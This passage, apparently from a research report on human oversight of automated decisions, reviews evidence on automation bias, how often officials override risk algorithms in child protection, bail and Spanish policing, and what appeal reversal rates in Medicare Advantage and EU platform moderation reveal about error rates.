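Explanations help people catch machine errors less often than their popularity with legislators suggests. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out unaided. The caseworker, like the father reading his letter, would therefore need an explanation that mentions the two wages, not a list of general factors. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics but did no better than those without AI.

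Explanations can also serve a purpose other than accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led participants to make fairer parole decisions.

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when this took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. The finding about effort supports requiring caseworkers to give reasons for approving a suspension as well as for cancelling one.

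*AI Watchdog* reports that withholding the output, or making people commit to a judgment before seeing it, reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But three interventions of this type failed to reduce bias among 373 participants who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked especially poorly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

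Users also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which the interventions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. In the benefits office, the caseworker couldn't use the score to decide which files to skim, so she would have to read every file properly and could review only about 25 a day instead of 200. Having her decide first on only a random tenth of her files would take less time, and would also give the office a steady measure of how often she and the program disagree.

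Warnings about bias had no visible effect in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The researchers told participants using the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those using the fair program that relying on it would not. Both groups followed their program equally often, and those with the generic program did not rate it as less fair. Judging by its title, another study, cited in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), found that warning people about AI errors made them less likely to take on the AI's bias. A general warning is easy to give, but it doesn't help the caseworker decide which file to doubt. A notice that the program sometimes counts a wage twice after a takeover would be more useful.

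**Showing uncertainty** affects people differently. Kahn and colleagues told some participants that the AI or analyst had been extensively tested and others that testing was still under way. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the source was well tested, but the description made almost no difference to the public. The descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the experiment shows that cadets paid attention to them but doesn't show that they improved the cadets' answers. In the benefits office, a label about reliability would help only if the office had measured the program's reliability on its own files.

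In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised trial they designed to test a more specific signal with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors see how accurate the model usually is and a colour that indicates its confidence in each case. As with the confidence scores on the EDPS checklist, the risk is that doctors may stop checking the green cases.

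**Sending only doubtful cases to a person** has the strongest numerical support and saves time, but it depends on the program flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong. The program could not detect a problem with the payroll file behind the family's score of 87, so it might have suspended that family automatically while sending a family that scored 79 to a caseworker. An office that uses this method still needs random checks of the cases the program is confident about, as well as reviews on request.

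*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends **training with known errors**, and there are indirect reasons to expect it to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Dratsch and colleagues used this effect to encourage trust by showing ten correct suggestions first. A trainee who sees the program fail in her first week may stay more careful. However, general training in AI did not protect the physicians in the 2025 trial. None of these experiments compared training on known errors with ordinary training, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

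Reviewers also need to know which evidence would reveal an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected the results, but not the ones that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident across tasks, although they found defects much more often in some than in others. A caseworker could likewise check the father's address, his children's ages and the rent, and still approve the suspension because she never compared the two wages.

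Without such guidance, people may redo the whole job. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants asked to oversee an AI that graded tests began grading the tests themselves. Others looked for tests with zero or full points, or unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse. This took less work but would have missed ordinary errors in tests with mid-range scores.

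### From the laboratory to the office

Randomized experiments can show that wrong advice causes mistakes, or that an explanation prevents them, but they can't easily show how large these effects are in real workplaces. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, where people earn more by working faster and usually have no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their normal work found much weaker bias or none.

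The radiologists and AI-trained physicians are exceptions, because wrong advice misled them even though they were experts. But doctors behave differently in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The doctors apparently weren't copying its text, but this doesn't show that they would have noticed an error in it.

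Experiments also contain far more errors than most working systems. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a program that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A caseworker who has seen 500 correct suspensions in a row may be less alert than a participant who sees 12 errors in 40 images, so laboratory detection rates may overstate how often she would catch an error. Most participants also finish within an hour, whereas over five years she could learn when the program fails or stop checking its decisions.

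Offices would most like evidence on the effect of time pressure, but that evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the effect may depend on the task. A ten-second limit in an experiment is also a poor substitute for reviewing two hundred files every day in a short-staffed office.

Experiments need to measure how much people rely on an AI, because participants' own accounts may not match their behavior. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow its recommendations than people who did not.

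The career risk of disagreeing with a program is almost impossible to reproduce in a laboratory. Gaudeul and colleagues came closest by interviewing 13 of their participants after the experiment. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. A recruiter in the experiment who went against the program risked a few euros, whereas a caseworker in the benefits office who wrongly cancels the father's suspension may have to explain to her manager why she overrode the program.

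## How often officials override algorithms in practice

Records from working systems cover decisions made under pressures that are hard to reproduce in experiments, such as a manager asking why an official disagreed with the program. Researchers can use these records to count how often officials departed from a program's output in thousands of real cases, but finding out whether the officials were right is much harder. Researchers have tried to do this for two American systems, one in child protection and one in bail, but for two well-known Spanish systems there is little more than an override rate.

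The American records end in 2017 and 2020. There seem to be no comparable figures from a health or benefits system in 2025 or 2026, so the benefits office has to learn from fields where the decisions are rather different.

### Calls about children in Allegheny County

When somebody phones Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, about possible child abuse or neglect, a hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving these workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which estimates from administrative records how likely a child is to be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen marks an investigation as "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

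*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines 11,802 calls up to December 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate by law. Workers investigated 66% of the calls marked "mandatory", so they overrode about a third of these flags despite needing approval to do so. They still took the tool into account, investigating 71% of calls that scored 18 or more, compared with 58% of calls that would have scored that high before the tool was introduced.

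The records are unusually informative because the tool was faulty. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. The researchers later recalculated the scores, which let them study real decisions workers had made when shown incorrect scores.

Workers overrode 43% of mistaken "mandatory" flags and investigated the other 57%. They overrode 34% of all flags, so their override rate for correct flags must have been slightly lower than that. Workers therefore noticed some of the errors, since they overrode mistaken flags at least nine percentage points more often than correct ones. The gap was probably not much larger, because most scores were right or nearly right.

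Call workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underrated calls that reached them, compared with 15% of the others. Their decisions are better evidence that the call workers were right than the recalculated scores are, because the social workers saw the families themselves.

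Even so, nobody visited the families whose calls the workers turned away. If a worker overrode a flag and the child was in danger, the county would learn of it only if something else brought the family to its attention. A recalculated score is only what the tool should have displayed, and even a correct score of 19 doesn't prove that an investigation was necessary, since, for example, somebody might have investigated the same family the week before.

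De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. Workers could still hear the call and open the county's records, which had the correct values for the entries that the tool read as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well. The tool did not explain its scores. If it had listed its inputs, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

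### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail judges in the United States decide whether a defendant stays in jail until the case ends. In one large mid-Atlantic city, an algorithm recommends release or detention, and the judge may depart from it for any reason. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there between October 2016 and March 2020.

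The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, rejecting 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

To evaluate the overrides, the researchers needed to know whether defendants would miss a hearing or be arrested again if released. Court records can show this when a judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, but not when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released. The raw records are therefore almost useless for comparing judges with the algorithm. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that all the detained defendants would have behaved well or badly.

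Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing judges within the same shift, when the court assigns cases more or less at random. Judges therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more than others. Among defendants below a certain risk score, for example, one judge may release 80%, another 90% and another 97%. The researchers measured how the rate of misconduct (missed hearings and new arrests) changes from strict judges to lenient ones, so they could estimate what it would be if judges released the whole group.

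They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, they compared her choices with the 83 defendants the algorithm scored as least risky. Otherwise, a strict judge would look skilful just because she keeps more people in jail.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have improved their results by choosing their overrides at random.

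The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told them apart. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after a hearing for a different defendant who had committed a violent offence while on release.

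These numbers may not apply to every reviewer. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the study is better evidence about quick decisions on paper than about careful review. The law also gave them a single goal, to release most people while keeping misconduct low, whereas officials elsewhere often have several. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify who belonged to the 10%.

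A benefits office can evaluate its overrides more easily. The father's earnings last month are the same whether the caseworker cancels his suspension or approves it, so the office can check a random sample of both kinds of decision without estimating what would have happened otherwise.

### The 95% in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. The officer can change the risk level, but according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers left it unaltered 95% of the time.

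Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, took the figure from a 2014 publication, so it may no longer hold. By January 2025 police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments for over 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). A new version of the system came with a new protocol, which took effect in June 2025.

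Eticas also reads more into the 95% than it can support. The figure is the share of scores left unchanged, but Eticas writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score, and concludes that they see it as more than a recommendation. Every officer might change one score in twenty, or a few officers might change many while the rest change none. The figure also doesn't measure whether the changes were right. Eticas worked without access to the system's data, after the ministry did not take up its offer of a free internal audit.

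A weaker source gives a similar figure for RisCanvi, the algorithm Catalonia's prisons use to estimate the risk that inmates will reoffend. About 100 staff members called validators decide whether the algorithm's rating is right. The head of the justice department's rehabilitation service estimated that they agree with it "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. No published count supports this estimate.

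AlgorithmWatch also reports accuracy figures from 2014, which help show whether RisCanvi was accurate enough to explain so much agreement. It rated 77% of reoffenders as medium or high risk (its sensitivity) and 57% of other inmates as low risk (its specificity). More than four in five of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures are consistent with a reoffending rate of roughly 11%. At that rate, out of 1,000 inmates, RisCanvi would have flagged 85 of the 110 who reoffended and 383 of the 890 who didn't. It would have been wrong about 408 inmates, while validators who agreed with it 95% of the time would have changed 50 ratings.

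Validators could not have caught all 408. A man with a one in five chance of reoffending probably won't, so a medium rating may have been sensible even for one who did. RisCanvi has also changed since 2014. But the ratings did not prove right often enough to explain how often validators agreed with them.

A more favourable explanation is that validators may often have reached the same view as RisCanvi themselves. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the algorithm, considers it about as accurate as human experts and says prison officials think well of it. But assessments of its quality conflict. An audit by the firm Dribia found no serious discriminatory bias, but Euronews (2024) reports that the audit also found the algorithm failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. The Catalan newspaper Ara reports that two academics found mismatches in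 some of its predictions, while the justice department cites a 2023 audit that praised its "robust predictive capacity".

A low override rate may also understate how often staff disagree with the algorithm. In both Spanish systems, staff answer the questions from which the program calculates the risk. An officer who thinks the risk level is too low could change the answer to a question whose answer is unclear, and the log would not record an override.

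| System | Period | Decisions | How often officials departed from the output | Whether they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | August 2016 to December 2017 | 11,802 calls | 34% of "mandatory" flags | Often, when the score was too low; less clearly when it was too high |
| Bail in a US city (Angelova and colleagues) | October 2016 to March 2020 | 37,855 cases | 18% overall; 12% of advice to release, 54% of advice to detain | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
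| VioGén (Eticas) | Figure from a 2014 publication | Unknown for this figure | 5% | Unknown |
| RisCanvi (AlgorithmWatch) | An official's estimate | Unknown | 5% or less | Unknown |

### Why officials go along with the program

Officials often have to justify disagreeing with a program but not agreeing with it. In the Spanish systems, according to Martínez Cristóbal's *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026), an official who departs from the risk rating has to write a detailed report for her superiors. If a prisoner she let out on leave commits a crime, or a man whose risk level she lowered attacks the same woman again, she alone takes the blame for ignoring an official calculation. If she follows the rating and it is wrong, her employer can blame the protocol or statistical error.

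This explains why a cautious person would defer, but Martínez Cristóbal relies on documents, so he can't tell how many people do. His conclusion that the AI Act's human oversight requirement is ineffective in practice is premature, since the Act's main duties for such systems don't apply until December 2027.

Research on bail supports the argument about blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared judges' decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less harmful to the judge by reducing her liability. In *Who decides?*, a summary of research on bail, Camner McKay (2025) notes that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. The judges had no new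 information about the defendant, but they could now point to the recommendation if the decision went wrong.

Fear of blame can also make judges stricter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Afterwards they went back to their usual habits, and misconduct by defendants had hardly changed. Tracking only the override rate would have shown a sudden change in how much the judges relied on the algorithm, although neither the algorithm nor their skill had changed.

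**Workload** probably matters too, though field evidence is limited. Eticas cites a suggestion that Spanish officers become less willing to question VioGén when they have more work. That would fit the behaviour of Poland's overworked employment advisers, but some of their managers also discouraged overrides, so it is hard to separate the two causes.

In the 2025 workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 students and researchers with marking experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. They marked everything again themselves, and complained of frustration, boredom and feeling useless. They were unsure what their job was and how much of the responsibility was theirs. One participant said the formatting of the answers made them fall back into old habits of grading exams.

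Participants also disliked some corrections more than others. One participant looked for answers with full marks, because this seemed most efficient, and felt guilty about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and found this more satisfying. Real reviewers may likewise be slower to correct mistakes that benefit the person concerned.

When the groups designed their own screens, two of them left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade and included only one for finishing the task. Without an "accept" button, an overseer has less reason to re-mark every test. But this design conflicts with regulators' wish for a record of how a person took part in each decision. The design makes sense if the overseer's job is to find the AI's weak spots, because clicking on every file would waste her time. In a benefits office where each suspension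 needs a real decision, a family's file would not show whether anyone had looked at it if the screen had no such buttons. A short exercise with twelve people can suggest what to ask officials about, but not how common these feelings are among them.

Public bodies can reduce some of these pressures. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, lists the controls that helped persuade an Austrian court that a process was not solely automated. These controls included training advisers to assess cases independently, routinely scrutinising results, discussing the outcome with the person concerned and offering an independent review. Talking to the person seems especially useful, because it gives the adviser facts that the program doesn't have. But an office could adopt all these controls and still punish advisers who disagree with the program, so it also needs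 to know what its advisers do.

### Three offices that cancel 3% of suspensions

In a hypothetical example, three benefits offices each receive 1,000 proposed suspensions from a computer program and cancel 30. The first office has an accurate program and attentive staff. In the second, exhausted staff miss most errors. In the third, staff notice most errors but have to defend every cancellation to a manager who counts them.

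| | Accurate program | Tired staff | Penalty for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed suspensions that are wrong | 32 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong suspensions that staff notice | 28 | 25 | 140 |
| Wrong suspensions that staff cancel | 28 | 25 | 29 |
| Correct suspensions that staff cancel | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Families who wrongly lose their benefit | 4 | 175 | 171 |

If officials decided a random sample of cases without seeing the score, the results would quickly identify the first office, because they would show that the program is wrong about 3% of the time there and 20% of the time in the other two.

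The second office is harder to distinguish from the third. Planting errors in files might not reveal the difference, because staff in both offices would approve most of those files. The office would also have to learn what its caseworkers think, and it could do this by having an outside researcher ask them for a verdict on a sample of files and promise not to pass their names to management. Caseworkers in the third office would object to about 70% of the wrong suspensions, compared with about 12% in the second.

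The log may also help explain why staff let suspensions stand. If they are tired, they will probably cancel fewer late in a shift or on days with more files. If they fear their manager, cancellations should jump when the office stops requiring staff to justify them in writing. The office could test this by dropping the requirement for a month in half of its teams. It should also record when somebody changes an entry and has the program score the family again, since staff can override the program this way without appearing to.

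The right remedy depends on the cause. Hiring more caseworkers would help the second office but do little for the third, where the extra staff would soon learn not to disagree with the algorithm. Removing the penalty for disagreeing would do little for people who don't see the errors.

Breaking the override rate down also helps, as the bail judges' 12% and 54% show. An office should separate overrides that help the affected person from those that harm them, and compare rates across groups of people, because an overall rate can hide these differences. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe earlier research on bail in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, they found no such difference in how workers treated the calls that should have had a "mandatory" flag.

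### Where the field agrees with the laboratory

The bail results fit the pattern in experiments, where people working with an algorithm tend to do worse than the algorithm alone if it predicts better than they do. Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other workplaces. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires, and doctors departed from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat mostly for reasons that differences between patients could not justify.

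Field studies and experiments also suggest that people contribute most when they have information the program lacks. The better bail judges made good use of such information, and the Allegheny workers had information from the phone call. In an experiment that Angelova and colleagues describe, an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' decisions only when the radiologists also received information about the patient's context.

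The evidence on automation bias is less consistent. The Allegheny workers followed 57% of mistaken flags, but they investigated about 45% of all calls, so they would have looked into many of the wrongly flagged ones anyway. This makes the 57% hard to compare with the 61% of wrong answers that participants adopted in one of the experiments. When the tool showed too low a score for a serious risk, the workers investigated about as often as when it showed the correct score. Few laboratory participants resisted wrong advice so well, perhaps because most of them had no other information and no child would suffer if they were wrong.

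Gains from algorithms also seem larger in the laboratory than in practice. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) tested a prison risk tool on members of the public, students and professionals, including some who work with the tool, and found that using it made their predictions more accurate. Courts that introduced such tools expected a sharp and lasting fall in the number of people in jail. According to research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the fall was much smaller or didn't happen, largely because judges differed so much in how closely they followed the advice.

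Experimenters usually count every error equally, but officials in the field seem better at catching the errors they fear. The Allegheny workers, who would fear leaving a child in danger, corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. By contrast, when clerical mistakes distorted recommended sentences in Maryland, judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations and follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences, according to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite.

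A caseworker whose manager asks only about money lost to fraud may be quicker to question a fraud score that looks too low than one that looks too high. An office can test for this by planting some errors that would cut off an eligible family and others that would let an ineligible family keep its benefit, then comparing how many of each its caseworkers catch.

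## How often decisions are reversed on appeal

If the caseworker misses the second wage, the family itself has to get the mistake corrected. It must find out about the decision and the program's part in it, get reasons it can dispute, appeal in time, wait, win, and recover what it lost in the meantime. People drop out at every step, so appeals data cover only those who got through.

Some of the best counts of reversals on appeal come from American health insurance. Medicare is the US public insurance scheme, mainly for people aged 65 and over, and more than half of those eligible get it through a private company's Medicare Advantage plan. Before such a plan pays for costly care, the patient's doctor usually has to ask permission, which is called prior authorisation. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy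 research organisation KFF, gives the latest complete figures, based on data that insurers must report to the government.

### From the denial letter to the care

Patients usually find out when a request is denied, but they are less likely to find out whether software was involved. Under a 2023 federal rule, Medicare Advantage plans must consider each patient's own circumstances and may not rely on an algorithm that ignores them, according to WTOP's *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026). But the national figures don't separate denials that involved software from the rest, so no national reversal rate for Medicare Advantage measures how often algorithms are wrong. A bill before Congress would make insurers report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI.

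In 2024 the plans decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. The share appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. The data don't show why so few people appeal. Some patients may accept that they don't need the treatment, while others may be too ill to appeal or may not know that they can.

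Appeals also take time. Patients who appealed after a plan refused to admit them to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay, waited six days on average for an answer, and 17% waited ten days or more. AHCA/NCAL, the nursing homes' trade association, cites these figures from federal inspectors in *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates* and says the delays prolonged hospital stays and interrupted patients' recovery. The first decision is usually much faster. In 2025 the largest insurers took a median of about a day to decide a non-urgent request, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

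Those who do appeal usually win. In 2024 insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that people appealed, roughly 380,000 out of 470,000. The 2025 figure of 67% is not directly comparable, because it covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers and KFF weighted it by enrolment instead of the number of appeals.

The reversal rate also depends on what happens when an insurer refuses an appeal. In 2025 the rate was 47% in private plans under Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans bought through the federal insurance marketplace. A Medicare Advantage plan that upholds a denial must send the case to an independent reviewer, but the other two kinds of plan have no such automatic step. Federal inspectors have suggested that this encourages Medicare Advantage plans to review appeals carefully. If so, a high reversal rate is partly a sign of a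 good appeals process.

A successful appeal can restore a patient's treatment, but it doesn't undo the harm of going without it. HealthDay's *She Struggled To Get A Lifesaving Drug* (2026) describes Margaret Hvatum, a 70-year-old with an immune disorder whose new plan refused to pay for a drug she had relied on for more than a decade. She missed several weekly doses, developed an infection and spent a night in hospital. The insurer also refused to pay the hospital charges of more than $18,000, and reversing the first denial would restore the drug without settling that bill. Her case may not have involved an algorithm, but the harm would be the same if it had.

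### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 10% of them, and the insurer reverses 80% of those 10,000. Assume that every reversal corrected a mistake and that the 2,000 denials the insurer upheld were right. Then 8,000 of the appealed denials were wrong, but nobody has reviewed the other 90,000. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if those 90,000 were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

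The 80% reversal rate covers only patients who appealed. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, which would make the overall error rate lower than 80%. But the patients least able to appeal, such as those who are confused, alone or very ill, may include many whom the insurer wronged.

If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *r* the share of appeals that succeed, the error rate lies between *a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*). The real figures leave the range almost as wide as the example does:

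| Denials | Appealed | Reversed, of those appealed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 10% | 80% | 8% | 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Admission to skilled nursing, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The figures in the last row come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It covered 19 companies with about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The inspectors concluded that "some" patients had at first been refused care they needed and that the denials nobody appealed were a cause for concern, and a 95% reversal rate does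 not support a stronger conclusion.

Both limits are also less certain than they look. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. In that case, the insurer's denial was correct given the documents it had, and the doctor could have avoided the appeal if the denial letter had named the missing one. Some insurers may reverse a denial because contesting the appeal costs more than paying. An insurer may also uphold a denial that was wrong.

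Narrowing the range requires examining denials that nobody appealed. The inspector general did this in an earlier review and found that 13% of the denials it examined met Medicare's own coverage criteria, WTOP reports. That is far below 80% and only a little above the 9.3% of all denials that insurers reversed on appeal in 2024. If the 13% and 9.3% figures measured the same mistakes, appeals would already be correcting about seven in ten of them. This is probably too optimistic, because the years differ and the reversals must include many requests that succeeded only after the doctor sent more documents.

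Rates also differ widely between kinds of care, so the national average of 80.7% is of little use to someone deciding whether to appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* cites the inspectors' finding that insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 12% for skilled nursing. The AHA, the trade association of American hospitals, reports that reversal rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%.

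### What the lawsuits have shown about algorithms

A lawsuit filed in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, denies care with an AI that is wrong 90% of the time, a figure that has been widely reported. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

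The lawsuit is about nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing her with about six million earlier patients. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of these denials were reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. In 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The allegation is serious because it suggests that the company could rely on people not to appeal, but the 90% figure covers only the 20 denials that were appealed, not the other 9,980.

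The claim that the program denied anybody care is also unproven. UnitedHealth Group states in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only doctors deny coverage and that they don't rely on nH Predict. Its care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other clinicians, may approve a stay but not refuse it. They use the program to plan a patient's discharge and to help set the next review date.

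Even on this account, the program could affect the result, because an early review date gives the insurer an early chance to stop paying. The plaintiffs also rely on internal documents that, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. A coordinator with that target would have a strong reason to refer a patient to a doctor once the predicted days ran out, whatever the patient's condition.

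A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and its program, nH Predict, in 2019. UnitedHealth later bought naviHealth. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, it's impossible to tell from the increase which of them caused it.

The inspectors' figures on naviHealth are weaker evidence against the program than they seem. NaviHealth denied 14% of requests for admission to skilled nursing, and insurers reversed 97% of the denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. But these were admission decisions from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for such decisions in May 2023. NaviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term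 acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, where the company says it doesn't use the program at all. If that is true, people or other rules produced those denials. It wouldn't rule out the program's role in cases like Lokken's, which are about ending a stay that has already begun.

The court hasn't decided the question. What remains of the case is mainly a contract claim, because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it, but not the source code or the data. The judge put off deciding whether the program makes coverage decisions. In September,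 her *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October 2026 to name their experts.

Another insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked a court on 30 October to let them represent three million people. They argue that only a class action could realistically deal with so many denials.

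### Complaints to online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act does much more than American insurance rules to ensure people are told that a machine took part in a decision. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must generally send the user a statement of reasons that discloses any use of automated means. The first decision may be fully automated, but Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are exempt.

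So the law involves a human only after the decision, and only if someone objects. It doesn't clearly require a person to read each complaint, since staff could "supervise" a program that sorts complaints and proposes answers. It also sets no fixed deadline.

According to the European Commission, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in this way by early 2026, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. No court or tribunal could reverse that many. But platforms make billions of these decisions a year, so nearly all go unchallenged. Many of the unchallenged decisions probably concern spam, whose senders have little reason to complain. If so, the overall error rate is far below 30%.

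A user can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform isn't bound by the result. The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

Appeals Centre Europe, one such body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its decisions went against the platform. But some were default decisions, which it makes when the platform doesn't send it the post. These count as reversals even though nobody judged whether the removal was correct. The difference may not matter much to the user, but a post about an election is of little use if it reappears a month later.

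### MiDAS: what rechecking every case revealed

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS to find fraud. The program compared claims with employers' records. If they didn't match, it sent the claimant questions, often through an online account they no longer used, and treated silence as a sign of fraud. The state then demanded the benefit back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

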